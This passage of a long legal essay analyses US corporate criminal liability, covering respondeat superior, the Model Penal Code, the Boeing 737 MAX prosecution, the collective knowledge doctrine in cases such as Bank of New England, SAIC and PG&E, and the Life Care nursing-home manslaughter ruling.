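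The decision was narrower than its later influence suggests. Robert Thomas, writing in the Arizona State Law Journal, points out that the Elkins Act, which banned rebates, already treated the acts of a railroad's agents as the railroad's own. Lower courts then applied the rule to statutes without such a provision, and by 1943 the Supreme Court treated the rule as settled.

### Any employee, even one who disobeys

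Prosecutors must show that an employee committed the crime. According to the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, its guidance for federal prosecutors, they must also prove that the employee acted within the scope of the job, which covers the kind of work he or she had authority to do, and meant at least in part to benefit the company.

The second requirement is easy to meet. In a 1985 case, a laboratory company argued that its subsidiary's employee had broken the law to advance his own career. The appeal court upheld the company's conviction because his promotion depended on the company doing well and staying out of trouble with its regulator. By that reasoning, almost any ambitious employee intends to benefit the employer. The requirement should still protect a company whose employee steals from it, a protection that section 250 does not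 clearly provide.

The offender's rank makes no difference. Some states have a similar rule. Under a Massachusetts model jury instruction, the offender need not be a director, an officer or even an employee, as long as the company gave that person enough authority over the project. In 2006 the state's highest court upheld a company's conviction for motor vehicle homicide after one of its drivers reversed a truck into a police officer and killed him. Lord Hoffmann had used a killing by a reckless lorry driver as his example of a crime for which an English company would not be guilty.

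A company can be guilty even if its managers forbade the crime. Hotels, restaurants and suppliers in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions to the city, and asked suppliers to contribute 1 per cent of their sales to member hotels. The hotels agreed to favour suppliers who paid and to buy less from those who didn't. This boycott was illegal under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. At one hotel, owned by Western International Hotels, the manager and his assistant twice told the purchasing agent not to take part. He threatened a supplier anyway, and later testified that he did so out of anger and personal pique.

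The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Western's conviction in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972). It reasoned that the person responsible for a competition crime is hard to find in a large, decentralised business, and that the company keeps the profits. It also reasoned that employees under pressure to make money are unlikely to give much weight to a general instruction to obey the law. The court held that the jury's acquittal of the hotel's manager was irrelevant to the company's guilt.

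The judges tied their reasoning to the Sherman Act, which does not generally require specific intent. Federal courts have since applied the rule about disobedient employees much more widely.

### The Model Penal Code's narrower rule

The Model Penal Code offered state legislatures a different approach. Under section 2.07, any employee's conduct is enough to make the company guilty of minor violations and of offences under statutes outside the Code that were plainly meant to cover companies. But the company generally has a defence if the senior person supervising the area where the offence occurred took due care to prevent it. A company is also guilty if it fails to perform a duty that the law specifically imposes on companies.

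For most serious crimes, including manslaughter, the prosecution must show that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence while acting for the company. A high managerial agent is an officer, or anyone else whose duties are so responsible that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. New York and Hawaii have similar tests, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 20.20* and the Hawaii State Legislature's code.

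This resembles the British senior manager test, but the words "recklessly tolerated" make it broader. An executive who knows that a subordinate may well be committing a crime, and unjustifiably lets it continue, can make the company guilty without taking any part in it. Section 250 has no equivalent wording, so a British prosecutor would have to show that the executive had personally committed an offence, for example by encouraging the subordinate.

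### What the pilots hid

The 737 MAX contained new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for high-speed manoeuvres that airline crews rarely encounter, and later extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off.

The Aircraft Evaluation Group, a unit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing admitted that two of its flight technical pilots had deceived this group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate, according to an earlier version of the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The group left MCAS out of its final report on training, and US airlines' manuals didn't mention it.

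In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157. Both times a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, attributes the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to the system. That account is incomplete, because Boeing had also built MCAS to act on a single sensor's reading.

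In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which here meant agreeing to obstruct the FAA's work by deceit. The two elements for attributing the pilots' crime to Boeing were not difficult to establish, because dealing with the FAA group was the pilots' job and Boeing stood to gain. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. The charge required both pilots to be involved, because an employee acting alone cannot conspire with his own company.

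Under section 2.07 the case would have been much harder to prosecute. The 2021 agreement that settled the charge said that the misconduct was not "facilitated by senior management" (Creamer Media, *Boeing settles 737 Max fraud charge with $2.5bn agreement*). Prosecutors would have had to argue that the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, was a high managerial agent because he spoke for Boeing on training. They could have argued this, but a jury might well have thought him too junior.

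Forkner was the only person to stand trial. In 2016 he discovered in a simulator how MCAS behaved at low speed and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said he then chose not to tell the FAA group. His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had not told him enough about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit him of wire fraud.

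Under the *Hilton* rule, Forkner's acquittal had no effect on Boeing's position, and he had faced a different charge, of cheating airlines out of money. Still, it is uncomfortable that a company confessed to a crime based largely on the conduct of a man whom a jury then cleared of a closely related one. A company may settle a doubtful case because it could lose customers and government contracts by going to trial, whereas Forkner faced prison and had a strong reason to fight.

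### The warnings that led to no charge

Other employees had pointed out dangers that had little to do with the training group. In a 2012 test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that airline crews would react within a few seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After the crashes, a House of Representatives investigation made public the documents that recorded the test and the engineer's question.

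Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant near Seattle that assembled the 737, also warned Boeing about conditions there. He saw exhausted workers and unfinished jobs piling up as Boeing raised production. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He urged him to stop the production line, but Boeing kept it running. After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to the board.

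There were several obstacles to a charge of reckless killing, although these warnings seem at first to be better evidence of recklessness than the pilots' messages.

The main obstacle to a homicide charge against Boeing was that federal law has no general offence of corporate homicide. Federal crimes exist only where Congress has created them, and each must be linked to some power of the federal government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) explains. The federal manslaughter statute covers only particular places and victims, such as killings on federal land. A separate statute punishes fatal negligence in running ships, and BP pleaded guilty under it after 11 workers died on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. No equivalent covers the makers of airliners. A homicide case would therefore have had to be brought under state law, and the prosecutor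 would have had to justify trying a case about crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Harlow (2011), in *Corporate Criminal Liability for Homicide*, called the American legal framework for such cases "ill fitting and largely ineffective" and proposed a model statute.

Proof would also have been difficult. Under respondeat superior, the employee who commits the crime need not be senior, but one employee must have committed all of it, unless a court will add together what several employees knew. American courts have disagreed about whether to do this since a bank's conviction in the 1980s. The engineer who asked about the sensor did not approve the design. Those who approved it could say that they trusted the assumption about how quickly crews would react. Pierson foresaw an accident, but he was warning about rushed assembly, and investigators mainly blamed MCAS and what crews had been told about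 it. A manager who ignored him may have been reckless about a danger that did not cause the crashes.

The deception was easier to prove because messages between two named pilots documented it, and prosecutors did not have to show that either had foreseen a crash.

In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor, who presided over the case in Texas, had to decide whether relatives of the people killed counted as crime victims with a right to be heard. He held that Boeing's conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them, according to the current version of the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. His ruling connected the crime to the deaths only to settle the families' rights, and no jury ever considered whether anyone at Boeing had knowingly risked lives.

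### From confession to dismissal

The 2021 settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families, according to JD Supra. The penalty was less than a tenth of the total. Prosecutors explained their leniency partly by noting that other Boeing staff had told different FAA officials about the expansion of MCAS.

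On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, in a post by the families' lawyer). That May the Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, objecting to the use of diversity policy in choosing an independent monitor and to the court's limited role in supervising the monitor.

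The two sides then signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing committed $1.1 billion to fines, compensation and safety spending, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. Prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the charge, citing the risks of a trial.

According to The Texas Lawbook, O'Connor called that argument "unserious" because the government already had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. He also agreed with the objecting families that the deal did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe. But he dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, holding that he could not refuse just because he disagreed with the prosecutors, FlightGlobal reported.

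In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit denied the families' petitions. It found that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families in 2025 and that the victims' rights statute gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

The 2025 deal created a second fund of $444.5 million for the families, divided equally among the estates of the dead, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. That is about $1.28 million for each person killed. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of one passenger on the Ethiopian flight, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Boeing had accepted civil liability for that crash in 2021, and in return the families gave up their claims to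 punitive damages. Those claims were the most likely way to get a jury to decide whether Boeing had consciously disregarded the danger.

### Does the rule punish companies for rogue employees?

Critics of respondeat superior usually object that it convicts companies that did nothing wrong. Dervan (2011) describes the standard as so minimal that a low-level rogue employee can make the whole company criminally liable. Weissmann and Newman argue in *Rethinking Criminal Corporate Liability* that prosecutors should also have to prove that the company lacked reasonable policies and procedures to prevent the crime. A federal appeals court in New York refused to add that requirement in 2009.

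The purchasing agent in *Hilton* disobeyed two direct orders, but he had complete authority over which suppliers the hotel used, and the court noted that his employer had not tried to enforce its instructions "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". So Western might well have been convicted under Weissmann and Newman's rule too. Their proposal would make more difference to a company that trained its staff and checked their work, but had an employee break the law anyway.

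Boeing doesn't look much like an innocent employer. The agreement limited the blame to two pilots, but their deception served a commercial aim set much higher in the company, which was to sell an aircraft that needed no simulator training. Defenders of the rule can fairly say that a company that rewards staff for a result should answer for how they achieve it.

Prosecutors' discretion also softens the rule. The Department of Justice's guidance says that it may not be appropriate to charge a company, particularly one with a robust compliance programme, for "the single isolated act of a rogue employee". It tells prosecutors to give most weight to the role of management. They also consider the company's record, its cooperation and the harm a conviction would do to blameless people.

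This helps, but a company can't enforce the guidance in court. A company that thinks prosecutors have misjudged it must risk a trial under a rule that gives it almost no defence, so most settle. Prosecutors' discretion can protect a careful company from an unfair charge, but it can also spare one that deserves leniency much less. It let Boeing avoid a conviction after the company had confessed and then broken its first agreement. Judges have little say in how prosecutors use this discretion.

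Thomas argues that respondeat superior is also too narrow, which he thinks is the more serious problem. In his view, the rule fails when the parts of a wrong are scattered among several people, even though the public most readily blames the organisation itself in such cases. Boeing's warnings fit his description, because the people who raised the dangers were not the ones who decided to accept them. Prosecutorial discretion can't solve this problem, because prosecutors can decline cases that the rule covers but can't lawfully win cases that it leaves out.

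## Bank of New England (1987): a company knows what its employees know between them

Respondeat superior works only if one employee committed the whole crime. When the elements of the crime are spread across several employees, American prosecutors have sometimes relied on the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees know. The doctrine became well known through the conviction of a Boston bank that failed to report a customer's cash withdrawals.

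### Thirty-one withdrawals

James McDonough withdrew large sums from company accounts at the Prudential Branch of the Bank of New England several times a month. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. According to *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987), the opinion of the federal appeals court in Boston, McDonough made 31 withdrawals above that limit between May 1983 and July 1984. Each time, he handed one teller two, three or four cheques at once, all for less than $10,000, and the teller gave him a single bundle of cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury demanded evidence from it.

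Prosecutors charged McDonough, the bank and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. All three individuals were acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

On appeal the bank argued that each cheque was a separate transaction, too small to report. The judges disagreed, because the regulations defined a transaction by the physical transfer of currency and the teller had handed over one bundle. The bank's state of mind was the harder question. The crime required a wilful failure to report, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew about its duty to report and specifically intended to break the law.

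### Employees A, B and C

The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew about the reporting requirement if any employee had learned of it in the course of the job. The judge added that if employee A knew one facet of the requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". Suppose one teller knew about the $10,000 limit, another knew that cheques cashed together counted as one withdrawal, and a supervisor knew which form to file. Under this instruction the bank knew the whole rule, even though none of the three could have stated it.

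The bank objected that this instruction let the jury convict it for having a poor communications network. The appeals court answered that companies "compartmentalize knowledge" by splitting their operations into small components, and that a company's knowledge is the sum of those components. It drew on a 1974 case about a trucking firm, in which a judge had held that a company can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all the information and understood its full meaning. The court thought the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a bank organised like any other large company.

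This is partly fair. A company divides up its work because specialisation is profitable, and it shouldn't be able to use that division as an excuse. But the bank's objection was also a good one, since employees can fail to put facts together simply because the company is disorganised. The separate requirement of intent protected a disorganised bank from conviction, because the judge had also told jurors not to convict for mistakes or accidents.

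### How much the doctrine mattered to the verdict

The judge also gave jurors two ways to find intent. They could find that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or that the bank as an organisation had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. For the second, they were to consider what the bank had done to inform its staff, check their compliance and carry out its own policies.

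A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because he was "a good customer". If the jury believed Wong, one employee had both the knowledge and the intent, and ordinary respondeat superior was enough. Three lawyers at Covington & Burling, a firm that defends companies, read the appeal decision this way, writing that the court does not appear to have relied on collective knowledge in its ultimate holding (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026, *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*).

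They are right about knowledge. Both head tellers knew the filing rules and how McDonough made his withdrawals, so nobody had to piece together knowledge of the rule from what different employees knew. In May 1983 an internal memo had told every branch manager and head teller to add up a customer's transactions for the day, and a bank auditor had discussed the subject with Orlandella and Murphy.

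Murphy does not fully explain the finding on intent. Wong described one occasion, but the bank was convicted on 31 counts, and the same jury acquitted Murphy of helping the bank to break the law. The appeals court also relied on the bank's indifference. Employees had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports, and the judges thought a jury could treat their failure to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable as flagrant indifference. Some of the convictions may well rest on the instruction about indifference, which is much less famous than the one about employees A, B and C but fits a company that ignores warnings more closely.

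### A false certificate

Nyquist and colleagues use an example to distinguish adding up employees' knowledge from adding up their intent. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows that there is a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but the federal crime requires someone to make it knowingly and wilfully. A did not know it was false, and B made no statement.

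Collective knowledge would treat the company as knowing both that it filed the certificate and what made the certificate false. Collective intent would go further and treat the company as having lied, although neither employee did. *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind* (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017) explains why many lawyers accept collective knowledge but resist collective intent. Two employees' facts can be added together because having enough knowledge is mainly a matter of quantity, but intent is a matter of quality, so combining their innocent purposes does not produce a guilty one.

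Courts have mostly been willing to combine employees' knowledge but not their intent. In 1990 a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, but required evidence that at least one of its agents had meant to join the conspiracy. Massachusetts courts add up employees' knowledge where a crime requires only knowledge, but refuse to do so for intent or for recklessness, which is important in homicide cases. In 2022 an appeals court there relied on employees' combined knowledge to find probable cause that a company had knowingly taken part in labour trafficking.

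Even adding up employees' knowledge has met resistance outside criminal law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 libel case, the newspaper's own files held stories that contradicted an advertisement it had printed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not show the Times "knew" the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to have that knowledge themselves. Solow's *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* treats the ruling as close to the opposite of collective knowledge. The Court was protecting the press from libel suits, so a criminal court need not follow it, but a company with an alarming forecast unread in its files would cite it.

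The example of A and B is loosely based on a 2003 civil case in which a federal appeals court declined to add up pieces of knowledge that were each innocent on their own. But the court did not require the person who signed a certificate to be the one who knew it was false. Otherwise, it said, companies would set up offices that did nothing but sign certificates. So if B had known that a false certificate was going to the agency, the company could be liable even though A signed it in good faith.

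### Science Applications and the "collective pool"

The fullest judicial criticism of the doctrine came in another civil case about conflicts of interest. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large contractor, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. It promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. Meanwhile, it was working for companies that were helping to clean up a nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and some of the material they recycled would fall under the Commission's rules once sold.

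The government sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for public money. The trial judge told jurors to treat the knowledge of all SAIC's employees as "one collective pool of information". They found that the company had knowingly made 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and the court ordered it to pay about $6.5 million.

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Tatel (2010), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the fraud verdict and ordered a new trial. The instruction allowed jurors to find SAIC liable even if nobody there knew about both the Commission's contract and the other work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. He called this "essentially negligence or mistake by another name". Tatel still found the evidence sufficient, because some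 employees had known about both, and a jury could have found against SAIC on that basis alone.

The government relied on *Bank of New England*. Tatel replied that the bank's guilt had depended on the wrongful intent of specific employees. He also thought that the False Claims Act already dealt with companies that compartmentalise information, because it defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Congress had adopted that definition in 1986 with "ostrich-like" executives in mind. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government may be able to use that structure to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

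That would help a prosecutor in Version D of the example, where the leaders arranged not to receive their researchers' reports. But the court was interpreting a civil statute, and it treated reckless disregard as "aggravated gross negligence". The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness is harder to meet, because somebody must have been conscious of the risk.

### The San Bruno explosion

Prosecutors came closest to winning a case on collective intent after a disaster when they prosecuted the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). One of its gas pipelines had ruptured in San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010. The fire killed eight people, injured 58 and damaged 108 homes, according to Judge Henderson's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State an Offense* (2015). Federal prosecutors charged PG&E with knowingly and wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules,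 and with obstructing the investigation. They charged no individual, and none of the charges was for the deaths.

A prosecutor had told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could consider "the actions of all of its employees" when judging whether PG&E had acted wilfully. PG&E asked Henderson to dismiss the indictment. At a hearing, according to Courthouse News, PG&E's lawyer argued that collective knowledge could not be used to show specific intent.

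In December 2015 Henderson refused. He relied on the 1974 trucking case and on the fact that the safety rules imposed a positive duty on the company. Crudo and Schalkwyk report that he held that if employees' knowledge showed PG&E had not met that duty, the company could be said to have "willfully" disregarded it.

This reasoning is stronger for duties to act than for other crimes. If the law orders a company to test its pipelines, and its staff know that nobody is testing them, the company disregards the duty simply by carrying on. Lying to an agency or joining a conspiracy is different, because somebody has to decide to do it. Henderson also noted that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to "aggregate innocent pieces of information". The test he applied was lenient to the prosecutor, because a judge can dismiss an indictment over mistakes before the grand jury only if they harmed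 the defendant.

At trial, however, Henderson told jurors in July 2016 that they could find PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had, according to Nyquist and colleagues, who cite the court's order on the instruction. Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, wrote soon after the verdict that this was the first case in decades to convict a company on a theory of collective intent. He said the judge had let jurors infer knowledge from what employees knew collectively, and wilfulness from the company's legal duty. The two accounts are compatible on knowledge but conflict on wilfulness, where it is safer to rely on Nyquist and colleagues because they cite the order.

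In August 2016 the jury convicted PG&E of five safety offences and of obstruction, and acquitted it of six other safety charges. Prosecutors had shown that the company knew its pipeline records were inaccurate or incomplete but failed to correct them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program* (2017). Henderson imposed the maximum fine, $3 million, and five years' probation under an outside monitor. He also ordered PG&E to spend up to another $3 million on advertisements about its crimes and do 10,000 hours of community service, 2,000 of them by senior staff. If the jurors followed the instruction, they believed that at least one employee had wilfully broken the rules, but no such employee stood trial.

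In 2016, another judge in the same district cited Henderson's 2015 ruling when he refused to dismiss charges that FedEx had conspired with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions. He went a little further than Henderson had, because the charges had nothing to do with a safety duty. The case ended before he had to tell a jury how to find the company's intent, and the prosecutors themselves had argued that their grand jury instructions concerned only knowledge.

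### The Justice Department steps back

In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that prosecutions for bribing foreign officials should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". That December he and Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, extended the point to corporate cases in general, saying that prosecutors should normally seek a criminal outcome against a company only when they could also charge an individual whose conduct counts as the company's.

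The policy changes less than it seems to, because federal prosecutors seldom used the doctrine and most of the crimes the Criminal Division pursues require an intent that the doctrine can't supply. Galeotti also allowed for exceptions, and a later administration could reverse the policy while there is still time to bring charges over current conduct. State prosecutors don't have to follow it. Federal prosecutors can still look for one guilty employee, or for evidence that a company's own policies show a culpable state of mind. Nyquist and colleagues therefore advise companies to avoid any appearance of exploiting their internal divisions, which prosecutors may take to be deliberate.

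A company that has forecast a disaster in writing benefits little from the policy. Its researchers' report names the people who knew, so an investigator can start with them and trace the warning up to whoever decided to go ahead.

### What should count as a company knowing something?

In a 1997 article, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein called the broad reading of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story". They argued that the leading cases are about wilful blindness. On this view, the Bank of New England deserved its conviction because its staff had good reason to suspect McDonough and chose not to ask.

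In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott (2026), a law student at the University of Chicago, finds a contradiction in this. A wilfully blind person avoids learning something, but in collective knowledge cases the employees already have the information and nobody has put it together. If the company is treated as a single mind, it both knows and avoids knowing. The contradiction disappears if an individual employee is the one who is wilfully blind. Solow argues that when an employee divides up information to avoid liability, prosecutors can attribute that deliberate act to the company and need no collective theory. But this doesn't cover a company where nobody put the information together because of habit or neglect, and Elliott is right that Hagemann and Grinstein's theory gives courts little help there.

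Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks both sides have misunderstood what adding up knowledge does. In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, he imagines a customer who withdraws $5,500 at one branch and $5,500 at another. Two tellers each know about one withdrawal, and a third employee knows that the bank must report totals above $10,000. Adding up their knowledge gives the bank those three facts, but not the fact that matters, which is that it must file a report. Somebody still has to notice that the same customer made both withdrawals and add them together.

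The same is true of Version C of the example, in which three teams each knew one part of the danger. Under the instruction in *Bank of New England*, the company knows all three parts. But nobody had drawn the further conclusion that the risk was 2 per cent.

Diamantis points out that an endless number of conclusions follow from any set of facts, so a court that attributed all of them would be treating the company as omniscient. If it attributed none, the doctrine would be useless. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, proposes deciding between these extremes by two factors:

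- Effort is what it would have cost the company to run a system that collected the facts and drew the conclusion.
- Obviousness is how similar companies would have handled the same information.

A bank would count as knowing that it had to report a customer's daily withdrawals if it could cheaply total them, as other banks do, but it would not count as knowing something that only months of costly analysis could have revealed.

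The proposal addresses a real incentive problem. Under respondeat superior, a company that investigates itself may create the knowledge that convicts it, while one that leaves information scattered is safer. If the law attributed to both companies the conclusions that were obvious and inexpensive to reach, scattering information would no longer protect a company. But courts ask about the cost of a precaution and the practice of the industry in negligence cases, so the proposal meets the same objection as Perrier's score for what a firm could have found out. Diamantis notes that his theory also has implications for recklessness, but applied there it could make a company reckless for failing to work out a danger that nobody saw.

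Obviousness could also favour defendants in a young industry. If no AI developer had a system for combining what its safety, sales and hospital teams knew, the example company would look no worse than its competitors. Evidence about other shipping lines helped the owner of the Herald of Free Enterprise in the same way.

Elliott would have courts examine the company's control systems instead. He draws on management cybernetics, a field founded by Stafford Beer that studies how large organisations regulate themselves. A control system has to discard most of the information it receives. A thermostat, for example, reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold". Companies do the same with their rules and forms, and they risk discarding something the law requires them to notice. Elliott would allow a collective knowledge instruction when the company's controls were too crude to gather, process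 and respond to the information it needed to obey the law.

That is easiest to judge when a statute spells out what the company must track, as the cash-reporting rules did. For a general crime such as fraud, Elliott suggests looking at other firms' best practice, whether the same kind of crime repeatedly went undetected, and how easily the company could have changed its system to catch it. A tax firm that filed a false return because the one employee who knew the truth was off sick would not be liable if the lapse departed from both its policies and the way it normally applied them.

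Elliott's account of the bank does not match the court's. He says McDonough used a different teller for each transaction, so nobody saw the total, but the appeal opinion records one teller and one bundle of cash each time. The bank's written rules were also adequate, since the branch manual required staff to treat several transactions as one if they came to $10,000 or more. The failure was in the practice at one branch over more than a year. Elliott's test still covers this, because it applies to how a company carries out its policies as well as to their content, but the case is a poor example of a control system that couldn't detect the problem.

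Elliott's test would show that a company had the information it needed but lacked a system capable of using it, which is close to the test of bad management in Britain's 2007 Act. He accepts that this would not prove the company had a mental state in the way a person does. An American legislature could create an offence like Britain's, but a court can't read one into a crime that requires knowledge or recklessness.

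## Can a company be reckless when no employee is? A nursing home, a power company and two statutes

The *Bank of New England* instruction let the jury add up what employees knew. Massachusetts prosecutors later asked the courts to go further and find a nursing home reckless even though no single employee had been. They were seeking to convict it over the death of a resident whose security bracelet was no longer listed in her records.

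### Julia McCauley's bracelet

Julia McCauley had dementia and brain damage, used a wheelchair, and lived in a nursing home that Life Care Centers of America ran in Acton, Massachusetts. In 1999 staff found her between the two sets of front doors. A doctor ordered her to wear a WanderGuard, a bracelet that sets off an alarm and briefly locks the doors when its wearer comes near them. A nurse had to check once a night that she had it on and that it worked.

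*Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc* (2010), a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, sets out what prosecutors expected to prove, though the case never reached a trial on these facts. In January 2004 the director of nursing asked an administrative employee to "clean up" the treatment sheets, which told nurses what care each resident needed. The employee misunderstood and deleted many doctors' orders, including the one for McCauley's bracelet. Two nurses were supposed to check every sheet independently at the start of each month. Two nurses checked in February and one in March, but all of them missed the deletion, and nobody checked in April.

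On the night of 16 April the unit was short of staff, and the nurse on duty was a substitute who did not know McCauley. He looked for a bracelet only if the treatment sheet listed one. In the morning an aide wheeled her to the nurses' station near the entrance. A few minutes later she went out through the doors without a bracelet, fell down eight steps and died of her injuries.

Prosecutors charged the company, but no employee, with involuntary manslaughter and with neglecting a resident. They proposed to combine the deletion of the order, the substitute's failure to check, and what various employees knew. The resident's regular nurses knew that she needed the bracelet, and others knew that she tried to leave. According to the prosecution, a nursing supervisor knew that the order had been deleted and did not restore it. The trial judge asked the higher courts whether the law allowed prosecutors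 to combine employees' conduct and knowledge in this way.

### Why the court refused to add negligence up to recklessness

In May 2010 the state's highest court said no to both charges. On manslaughter, its reasoning ran as follows:

1. Involuntary manslaughter in Massachusetts requires wanton or reckless conduct, which means disregarding a high likelihood of harm to others. Even gross negligence is not enough.
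2. A company commits this crime only through respondeat superior. An individual must have committed the offence while working on the company's business, with authority from the company to do that work.
3. A company therefore has a guilty state of mind only if at least one employee who acted, or failed to act, had it at the time.
4. The employees in the prosecutors' theory had been negligent at worst. One negligent person who causes a death is not guilty of manslaughter, so several negligent people cannot make their employer guilty of it.

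The judges called the prosecutors' theory "illogical" and thought it unfair, because a conviction would brand the company with a degree of guilt that nobody in it had reached. Life Care said that if convicted it would also lose its licence to treat patients under Medicare and Medicaid, the big public health insurance programmes, and with it the whole business.

The prosecutors relied on *Bank of New England*. The judges replied that the bank's crime was a regulatory offence that essentially required only knowledge. This understates what the offence required, because the jury in Boston also had to find that the bank had broken the law wilfully.

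"Illogical" is also too strong. It fits an attempt to add one employee's carelessness to another's, but the prosecutors also wanted to combine what different employees knew. One person who knew that McCauley needed the bracelet, that the order for it was gone and that she kept trying to leave, and who did nothing, might well have been reckless. The better objection is that nobody had to face those three facts together and choose what to do. English judges had refused to aggregate faults after the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, even for a crime of negligence, where this objection is much weaker.

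The home's double-checking system shows how much danger can build up without anyone choosing it. Suppose each check independently misses a deleted order one time in ten. All six checks due between February and April would miss it one time in a million. The three that nurses carried out would all miss it one time in a thousand, so skipping the others made the failure a thousand times more likely. The real odds were worse, because the same supervisor did two of the three. A safety engineer would call the skipped checks a very serious failure of the organisation, yet each nurse who skipped one could reasonably have thought of it as a small lapse.

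Massachusetts has an unusual definition of recklessness, which makes the refusal more striking. In 1944, after the Cocoanut Grove nightclub fire in Boston killed 492 people, the state's highest court held that a defendant who did not realise the danger could still be reckless if an ordinary person would have realised it. Prosecutors there don't always have to prove awareness, but they still have to find one person whose conduct was reckless. Massachusetts also requires a "high likelihood" of harm, which is stricter than the Model Penal Code's "substantial" risk, and a forecast of a 2 per cent chance might not meet it.

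The court did not formally decide whether prosecutors could add up employees' intentions, because the trial judge had asked only about knowledge and conduct, but its reasoning strongly suggests they could not. It also did not review an earlier ruling that the company could stand trial on the nursing supervisor's conduct alone. She had carried out one of the February checks and the only one in March. Colleagues testified that they had discussed the deletions with her, but she denied having known of them when she checked the sheet. If a jury believed her colleagues and thought her reckless, the company could be guilty through her in the ordinary way.

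### A diesel spill and a cleaning company

*Life Care* also left room for courts to add up employees' knowledge in crimes that require only knowledge. The Massachusetts Appeals Court did this in 2011, in a case about a locomotive that leaked diesel at a railyard in Ayer. State law required the railroad to report a spill of ten gallons or more within two hours of learning about it. One employee told a dispatcher that hundreds of gallons had escaped, but about 17 hours after staff first reported the smell of fuel, the company still had not told the authorities, who heard about the spill from an anonymous caller instead.

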